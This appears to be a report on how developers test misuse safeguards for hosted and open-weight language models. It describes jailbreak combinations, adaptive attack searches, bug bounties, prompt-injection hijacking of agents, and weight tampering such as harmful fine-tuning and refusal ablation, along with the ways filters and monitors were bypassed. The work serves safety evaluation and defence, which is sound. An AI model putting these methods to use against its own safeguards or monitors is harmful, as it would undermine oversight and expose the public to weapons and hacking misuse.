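Companies other than the developer may also host an open-weight model. Each host chooses its own filters and account rules, so the developer's tests reveal little about them, and an attacker can look for the most permissive host. Tse and colleagues nevertheless regard hosts and download sites as the main remaining places to check customers and monitor use. They acknowledge that restrictions on a model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

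A thief who steals a hosted model's weights gains every power in the right-hand column of the table, but fewer people can steal weights than download them. Zhang summarises five tiers of thief defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ranging from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000. In a safety policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is reassuring only as long as whoever does steal the weights keeps them private.

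A developer may also offer a model through its own interface first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, with less than two weeks between the two releases. Z.AI described a more cautious sequence for GLM-5.3, in which selected security partners tested the model first, wider access through an interface followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The hosted period can reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans, but this helps only if the developer would delay the weights over what it finds. The threat statement should describe the open release from the beginning, because any assurance based on filters and bans will stop holding within days or weeks, once the weights are out.

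### Costs, benefits and other models

Very large models are expensive to run, which gives some protection against misuse of their open weights. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Zhang gives a price of roughly $40,000 for one suitable Nvidia processor, which is more than the novice's whole budget in Clymer and colleagues' example.

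The cost of hardware protects against private use by individuals much better than against misuse in general. A novice who can't afford the hardware can rent access from a host. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two Claude models from the preceding months. Only the people who remove the safeguards need to be able to retrain the model, and they need to do it only once. An evaluator should therefore state which attackers the cost of hardware would hinder.

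The low price is also one of the benefits of open weights. Smaller companies can build on an advanced model without training their own, which reduces the dominance of a few large firms. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can keep that data on their own premises. Some safety research, including some of the UK AI Security Institute's, requires direct access to the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims. Security teams can adapt a model to defend their own networks. Because released weights cannot be recalled, users can also rely on a model that its developer cannot change or discontinue.

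Attackers can also choose among models. If an unguarded model already gives the same help, keeping another model's weights private achieves little, so a release decision has to consider marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what is already available. For the same reason, a hosted model's safeguards matter most while it can do something dangerous that open models cannot. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

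An attacker may also use several models together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers have both a weaker open model with no safeguards and a stronger hosted one with many. They might ask the hosted model only questions that look harmless and use the open one for the incriminating parts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, away from the provider's monitoring. A threat statement for a hosted model is therefore too optimistic if it assumes the attacker has no other tools.

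### One model released in two ways

Suppose a developer has built a model that could help a novice plan an attack with a known biological weapon. The developer has not decided whether to host the model or publish the weights, so it writes a threat statement for each option. The figures below are invented, except for the novice's budget, which follows Clymer and colleagues.

| | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
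|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A novice working alone | The same novice, using a version that a professional team has altered and published |
| Access | An ordinary account, plus weaker open models | The weights, on private or rented computers |
| Skill | Can write prompts and copy jailbreaks | The team can retrain the model and connect it to other tools |
| Money | $30,000 | $30,000 for the novice and $1 million for the team |
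| Time | Six months, less any time lost to bans and repairs | No limit |
| Failure | The novice gets usable answers to most of the experts' questions | Any altered version helps the novice substantially more than existing models do |

The novice's aim and budget are the same in both columns, but in one of them somebody far more capable has done the difficult part, so the tests have to differ too.

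| Test | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests and old jailbreaks | On the whole system | On the model alone |
| New, adaptive jailbreaks | On the whole system | On the model alone, with full control of the prompt and the start of the answer |
| Getting past filters | Yes | Drops out |
| Getting round bans and identity checks | Yes | Drops out |
| Speed of detecting and repairing a jailbreak | Yes | Drops out |
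| Tampering with the weights | Only if customers can fine-tune the model | Added |
| Capability after malicious fine-tuning | Only to estimate the damage from a theft | Added |

Jailbreak tests stay on both lists but matter much less for the open release. If a team can remove the refusals by retraining, needing 40 hours to find a jailbreak hinders only people who don't know about the retrained version. A poor result is still informative because it means people can get past the refusals without retraining the model.

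The developer's options after a failed test also differ. If the hosted version fails, the company can tighten a filter, check customers more strictly and test again, before or after launch. If the open version fails, the company can respond only before it publishes the weights. It has to change the model itself, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data and retraining, or keep the weights private.

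## Testing safeguards through prompts

Developers need to know what an attacker could get from a model through prompts alone, whether they plan to host the model or publish its weights. To test this, they first decide which harmful requests to use, who or what will attack, how much effort to allow, how to keep practice separate from scoring, and when to stop. Each decision can make the same safeguards look stronger or weaker.

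### Choosing the requests

Good test requests are hard to write because many requests are harmful only in their stated purpose. If an attacker can delete the purpose and still get the same answer, the test measures whether the model refuses a stated purpose, when it should measure whether the model withholds dangerous knowledge. For their July 2026 comparison of four hosted models, Timm and colleagues therefore wrote two kinds of request. Half of their 360 requests ask for technical content that has little legitimate use, whatever the stated reason. The other half are less technical but plainly malicious. The set has 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

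A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated candidate requests for the technical half, and two outside specialists rated each one the team selected. The specialists mostly agreed, except about chemistry and explosives, where a procedure may be as useful in industry as in making bombs. A request with a common legitimate use makes a poor test, because it may be fine for a model to answer it.

Human attackers can't try hundreds of requests by hand for every attack they invent, so campaigns that rely on them use far fewer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic set participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 reports contained a fairly detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. With so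 few questions, replacing two or three could change the result. The paper recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

### Combining known techniques

The easiest attacks to produce are combinations of existing tricks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three present the harmful request in a form such as a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add context such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 disguise the content by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, of which the team tested 1,500. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

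The random draws show what someone with the toolkit but no skill could find. They also support statistical estimates, because nobody hand-picked them. The expert's combinations show how much more a skilled person could find.

Trying every combination on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million tests, so the team screened them in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain. It advanced, for a given model and domain, if it worked on at least half of them.
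2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain, again with a threshold of half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage took 240,000 tests. A short screen like this occasionally discards a good attack by chance. If a combination has a 75% chance of working on each request, it will fail the first stage about 3% of the time. These misses make models look slightly safer than they are, but the effect is too small to matter much here.

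| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The table counts a combination if it was universal in at least one domain. About 6% of the random combinations met that standard against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The models and domains that were weak against random combinations were also weak against the expert's, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Protection in one domain did not carry over to the others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four domains.

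None of the sampled attacks succeeded against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a real achievement, since the same attacks broke two competitors hundreds of times. But no successes in 1,000 random draws is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Across 100 million combinations, the number of working jailbreaks could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 300,000.

A more serious limit is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues note that methods which search against a live target can be particularly effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The counts are therefore minimums, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are at least as weak as the table shows. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed a demanding first round, but a developer would still need to run an adaptive test on them.

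### Attackers that adapt

A program can adapt attacks without tiring, record everything and give each model the same number of attempts. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used such a program to develop hijacking attacks tailored to each model. It ran the search five times and plotted the best attack's success rate after each new candidate attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but fewer than the closed American models.

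A curve like this is more informative than a single success rate because it shows how much an attacker gains from extra effort. However, CAISI's search covered only one malicious task and one route into the agent's data. A program also tends to try the kinds of attack that its designers thought of.

Experts can notice something odd in a reply and follow it up, and they can tell a useful answer from one that only sounds impressive. But their time is expensive, and the result depends on whom the developer hires. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 19 red-teamers with doctoral-level backgrounds in biology attacked the model through its API for ten days, sharing their discoveries as they went. In about 380 hours they reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use to someone developing a biological weapon, and that its output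 monitor would have blocked all three.

OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from a larger campaign on Gray Swan's red-teaming platform, where participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports. It reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI judged finished attacks, and a person blocked by the monitor while working would have revised the attack and tried again.

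OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the company gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off account bans. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI repaired them, and the institute attacked again. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, and one of its jailbreaks for GPT-5 got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still repairing that weakness when it published the system card.

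Privileged access lets a small team find weaknesses that outsiders might need much longer to discover, which makes it difficult to work out what the result means for outsiders. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would have triggered many warnings while developing such a jailbreak and eventually lost the account. That is plausible for one person with one account, but less so for a group that spreads its attempts across many accounts.

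A developer's summary of an outside test can also give a different impression from the tester's own account. FAR.AI spent 80 hours testing GPT-5 over one week. According to OpenAI's system card, FAR.AI found a potential attack that bypassed the monitoring system but greatly reduced the quality of the answers, and it found no complete jailbreak with high-quality output. FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reports that the team was able to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI fixed the weakness before release. Both accounts can be true, since an attack can evade every filter and still produce poor answers.

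### Bounties

A bounty attracts people with ideas that neither the developer nor its contractors would have had, and the developer pays mostly for success. But the developer has little control over how hard participants try, and they work towards whatever earns the payment.

Anthropic's bounty tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Sharma and colleagues, 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 were active. The company described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. It received 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

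This conclusion depends heavily on the threshold. Nine of the reports contained answers to at least seven questions at that level of detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, and all nine might qualify under that definition. Sharma and colleagues argue that many high-scoring answers scored well only because they were very long or because the question had been softened, and that these answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

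Simon Willison, a programmer who covered the bounty on his blog, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is sound because an attacker can use different jailbreaks for different questions, as Sharma and colleagues recognise. They combined all the reports from each participant and found that nobody had answered more than six questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But they did not combine reports across participants. Four reports answered even the hardest question at the half-detail standard, so the participants as a group had answered all ten, and people who shared their methods could have done the same.

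The filters in this bounty were also too strict to deploy. They would have blocked about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, but the bounty's participants had attacked only the stricter version.

### Setting the budget

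The testing budget, which testers usually express in hours, should match the attacker in the threat statement. Total hours can mislead, because a thousand people working for an hour each won't find what one person finds in a thousand hours. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants in their bounty spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), an average of about 26 hours per active participant.

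Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in a later campaign found four jailbreaks that each worked on all eight of the campaign's questions. Participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. A similar jailbreak for an improved system took 100 hours. If everyone gives up after a few days, a campaign can total thousands of hours without finding such an attack. Testers should therefore report the longest sustained effort by one person or team as well as the total hours.

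The size of the reward also affects how long people persist. Participants in the first bounty could collect the reward once their attack produced answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000, added a bonus for more detailed answers and cut the payments for attacks that worked on few questions.

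Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the filters. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
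| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A small filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| An activation monitor that passes suspicious exchanges to a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The number of queries varied more than threefold, so the paper compares vulnerabilities per thousand queries. This rate fell from 0.019 for the first system to 0.005 for the last, which was attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. However, the counts are too small to prove much. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two systems. The final system may well be the strongest, but its practical advantages are easier to establish. It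 refused only 0.05% of real traffic and added about a fortieth as much computation as the second system.

The third system shows the risk of relying on one kind of attacker. Nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A developer with only the bounty result would have misjudged how the system would fare against such a team.

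### Keeping practice separate from scoring

If a team tries many attacks and reports the success rate of the best, part of that rate is probably luck. CAISI avoids this by choosing attacks on one set of scenarios and measuring their success on another. For each model, it tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks with four malicious tasks and three ways of planting them (an email, a calendar event and a document), then selected the best attack for each pairing of task and route. A sensible attacker would similarly practise before trying the real target. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

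Timm and colleagues only partly separate the requests used to screen attacks from those used in the final stage. Their second stage uses new requests, but the 72 requests in the final stage include the 32 from the earlier screens. This overlap slightly favours the attacks that passed those screens. It probably makes little difference to the results for models with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, and none for models with zero.

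Bounties usually show participants the questions that will decide the payout. Anthropic began to supply practice questions with their marking schemes, which improved the quality of submissions, but attackers still knew the eight questions used for scoring. An attack tuned to those eight might fail on others, so such a bounty can make a safeguard look weaker than it is. Developers could check whether a supposedly universal jailbreak works more broadly by testing each submitted attack on a few questions that participants haven't seen.

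Developers also need to test a filter on attacks it wasn't trained on. Cunningham and colleagues tested their activation monitor on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. Splitting the data by person is stricter than splitting it by prompt, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

### Deciding when to stop

A team should decide in advance when it will stop testing, because otherwise it may stop after an encouraging week. Stopping at the first universal jailbreak saves money and is reasonable if one jailbreak is enough to block the release, but the developer then learns about only one weakness and may fix it while leaving several others. Stopping after a fixed number of hours or queries allows fairer comparisons between models. Continuing until the team no longer finds new kinds of attack gives the developer the most useful information,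 but this stopping point is harder to define and to budget for.

Anthropic followed its first bounty with a public challenge of eight questions in February 2025. According to an unofficial online summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 active participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the system. The system held for five days. Four people eventually got past all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak. If the company had closed the challenge after four days, it could have reported that hundreds of people had failed to break the system. A report that testers found no jailbreak therefore needs to include how much effort they put in.

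After developers repair a safeguard, they should count testing hours from zero again, because the earlier hours tested a different system. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* continues the search after release by rewarding people who find universal jailbreaks, and the company uses the same attacks to check whether its monitoring detects them.

### How campaigns go wrong

Two signs of **too little effort** are a success rate that is still climbing when the budget runs out and a team that tried only public attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says his red team at UK AISI had broken every model it had tested, and he compares two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break, with an attack the team already knew, and the second took more than seven hours. A two-hour test would have passed the second model. Davies also describes a model that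 took around five hours to break on biological misuse and around ten minutes on other harms, so a campaign needs a separate budget for each domain.

**Attacks tuned to another model** can make the target look more robust than it is. The sign of this is a large gap between the results of borrowed attacks and those of attacks made for the target. With public hijacking attacks alone, CAISI would have recorded GLM-5.2 as unbreakable, but its tailored search hijacked GLM-5.2 sooner than it hijacked the American models. Borrowed jailbreaks may also make answers vaguer. When CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cyber requests, the model refused most of them even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its replies. A tester who sees this should suspect that the attack is confusing the model and have someone adapt it before concluding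 that the model is robust. The expert combinations in FAR.AI's study have the same weakness, because the red-teamer did not tune them to any particular target.

Capability tests generally require filters to be off, while safeguard tests require them to be on. CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure capabilities and turned them on to measure refusals. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, which is the right setup for evaluating the model as a download but may understate the protection in Z.ai's hosted service. If testers leave the filters off by mistake during a safeguard test, blatant requests reach the model and the logs show no blocks. If they leave the filters on during a capability test, scores fall mainly in sensitive subjects. Testers would notice that the filters were off if they sent a request that the filter is certain to block,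 both at the start and at the end of each campaign.

Harmful text can also get through while the filter is on, because of a fault elsewhere in the system. UK AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful text enter or leave without any check. One report in Anthropic's first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until the company discovered that its system had continued to release up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues set this report aside because the filter itself had worked. Setting it aside makes sense in research on filters, but a developer deciding whether to release a model should count such a fault as a failure, because the harmful text would still reach users.

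GLM-5.2, which is sold as an agent, refused most openly malicious cyber requests in chat. CAISI also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model works as an agent and tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, so its refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its behavior as an agent. However, the exploit tasks did not state a malicious purpose, a difference CAISI itself points out, so the contrast does not prove that models refuse less when they act as agents. Repeating the tasks with an openly criminal purpose would help show whether the framing or the agent setting explains the difference.

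Some of an agent's weaknesses are in the software around the model, so a list of harmful questions would not reveal them. In July 2025 CAISI found two such security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, they succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

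## Testing whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

Prompt tests on an open-weight model show only what people can get it to do without altering it, so developers also need a tamper test. In a tamper test, the tester changes the model's weights or internal workings, as an attacker would, and then checks whether the model still declines harmful requests.

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes little of what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares fine-tuning (further training on new examples) to a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. The abilities remain, and a little more training can make them accessible again.

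### Ways to tamper with a model

The main families of tampering make different demands on the attacker.

| Family | Data | Computing power | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning of all the weights | Sometimes only a few harmful examples | Enough to retrain the whole model | Basic experience of training models |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Sometimes only a few harmful examples | Much less | Basic experience of training models |
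| Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak | Harmful examples that include the jailbreak | As for other fine-tuning | Some knowledge of jailbreaks too |
| Refusal ablation, which edits out the internal signal behind refusals | Sample requests | Little, because there is no training run | Little, if someone has published a tool |
| Latent-space attacks, which disturb the model's internal numbers while it runs | Sample requests | Modest | Some understanding of the model's internals |
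| Relearning, which teaches the model a subject it lacks | A large body of text on the subject | More, because there is more text | Enough knowledge to find the right text |

A company can weaken a model's refusals without noticing by fine-tuning it on harmless examples, such as its own customer-service records.

Besides removing refusals, attackers can train a model to be better at a harmful task. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* and called it malicious fine-tuning. A tamper test checks only whether the safeguards survive.

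### How small changes overturned early results

By 2024 several research groups had published training methods meant to make refusals hard to remove. One of them, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, and found that the protection depended heavily on incidental details of the test. Shuffling the attacker's training examples, or repeating the attack with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), could break a defence that had passed its inventors' tests.

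An attacker could make such changes without understanding the defence, and might make them by accident. The original tests measured resistance to one particular training run, but readers took the result as resistance to fine-tuning in general. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparison. They found it expensive and delicate, and they cite Qi's work among the evidence that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

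*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers introducing defences meant to survive changes to the weights often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (individual updates to the weights). When other teams attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

### What a sound tamper test includes

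Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark to make such results comparable. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, and an attack on the model's internal representations. The design meets most of the requirements of a sound test.

A tester needs several families of attack because no single one is always the strongest. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, so testing with that attack alone would have understated the danger for the other seven. Even the study's nine attacks left out refusal ablation, which is one of the attacks that require the least compute.

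Each attack also needs to be tested with a range of training settings, such as the number of steps and how far each step moves the weights. If the steps are too small, the refusals survive and the defence looks strong, but if they are too large, the model stops producing sensible text. A real attacker who picks bad settings will try others, so Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 trials for every pairing of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all.

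The best result in a sweep of 40 trials may be due to a lucky random seed, so testers should rerun the most successful settings with new seeds and report the spread of results as well as the maximum.

The tester should also state the attacker's largest budget, including the number of examples, training steps, computing time and number of trials. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little without these figures. As in prompt tests, the budget should match that of the attacker described in the threat statement.

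Finally, the tester has to check that the altered model is still useful. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they set no limit on the damage to its abilities, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with every request, but its answers may be too poor to help anyone. They therefore counted only versions that lost no more than 10% of their original MMLU-Pro score.

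That limit is sensible but fairly rough. With 560 questions, chance alone could move a score by a couple of percentage points. MMLU-Pro also measures general ability, and a model may keep that while losing a specialised skill, or the reverse. A developer worried about biological weapons would want to test biology directly.

### How the models and defences fared

Hossain and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, a grading program that gives higher scores to replies that comply and are specific and convincing. Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack while keeping most of its general ability. Among models of seven to eight billion parameters with no added defence, these scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

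Most of these models are small by current standards, but the larger ones in the study were no more resistant to tampering. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, and the 8B version reached 0.83 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning. The effect of post-training varied by model family. Post-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful after tampering than those without post-training, while the reverse was true for Llama 3.

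Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Of these defences, TAR limited the damage most, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. The 10% limit doesn't help much here, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one, whose score had already fallen.

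The team then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. On the two models for which the paper makes the comparison, four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) barely changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, below the 10% expected from random guessing on a test with ten options. The attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

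Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. The tuned defences all failed against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, with harmfulness scores of 0.82 or higher.

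The Qwen result could matter to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because customers who want to train on harmful examples have to hide them among harmless ones. It doesn't help against someone who has the weights, because that person can train for more than 64 steps and use more than 2% harmful data.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these defences try to stop a model from using dangerous material it has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some using the full collection and others using a version without documents related to biological threats.

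The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from specialised biology texts. It passed any document with two or more of these terms to a small classifier, which checked whether the content was of concern. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The two-stage process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

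The team tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The models scored much lower on these questions and did no worse on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on threat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood.

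This is the most encouraging result on tampering, but the attack used little computing power. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the text in the original training. Training on them would take roughly nine hours on one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre processor, assuming the usual six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and 40% of the processor's peak speed. An attacker's main difficulty would be collecting that much relevant text. A well-funded group could train for far longer, and the experiment does not show how well the models would resist that.

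The filtered models could also use the missing information without retraining when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Anyone who runs a model privately can connect it to a search engine or give it a folder of papers, so the filter works only to the extent that the attacker lacks good sources. It may still hinder novices, who are the least able to find the right papers or notice when one is wrong, but it would hinder experts much less.

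O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked well alongside Circuit Breaking, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its processing of harmful text. Circuit Breaking offered some protection against attackers who supplied information in the prompt, and filtering offered none. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information. Testing each attack separately would have missed this, so a tamper test should also combine attacks.

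Their models were small, and they stopped training the unfiltered model when it answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology left in its training data. Filtering is also less useful against harms that require no specialist knowledge, such as writing threatening letters.

### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

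Filtering is hard to apply to hacking because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Moonshot nevertheless announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar aim of separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

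Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, presents the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. According to Maier's (2026) summary of the cybersecurity section, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

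Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program with the program's usual defences switched on. Maier gives the scores with and without the filtering, and Constantin adds Moonshot's figures for two other models.

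| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this, and Moonshot deserves credit for doing so. However, the filtering had a small effect. It removed fewer than ten of the 57 percentage points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3.

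Even that difference may be due to chance. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), which suggests that the test had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, the filtered model failed on two more tasks than the unfiltered one. It would take a couple of hundred tasks to detect a difference of this size reliably.

According to Maier, Moonshot's stated goal was also modest, in that the company did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability. It rates K3.1 Pro below closed models that have been public for at least three months. Filtering could serve that goal without making the model completely safe. Moonshot also argues that an open model helps defenders, for instance when they check old code that nobody has reviewed.

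But Moonshot's figures are for the model before anyone retrains it. Moonshot also began filtering later than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered from the start of pretraining. K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and presumably keeps whatever K3 learned about security, which may make the lost skill easier to restore.

A tamper test would train the released weights on public security material, using several methods and a stated budget, and then repeat both the exploit test and a test of ordinary coding. Moonshot is unusually well placed to run it because it has the unfiltered version for comparison. It could report how much training the released model needs to reach 90.5%. The filtering adds very little protection if a few hundred examples are enough, and rather more if an attacker would have to build many realistic hacking exercises for reinforcement learning. The test should also give the model security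 manuals and a search tool, since the filtered biology models were weakest when the prompt supplied the missing information.

The refusals need a separate test. FAR.AI got past them with a few lines of text, so an attacker may not need to change the weights. But a company that plans to adapt the model would still want to know how well the refusals survive its changes.

Moonshot had little time to get outside help with the test before release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November, less than two weeks after the announcement. Outside researchers can run the test now that they have the weights, but their results will come too late to change the release.

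### If every safeguard can be removed

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues for wider access to AI for cyber defence. He assumes that attackers can strip the safety training from open-weight models and then train them to be more useful for attacks than closed ones. The results in *TamperBench* support the claim that safety training can be stripped for every model in the study. Such consistent failures can make tamper tests seem pointless.

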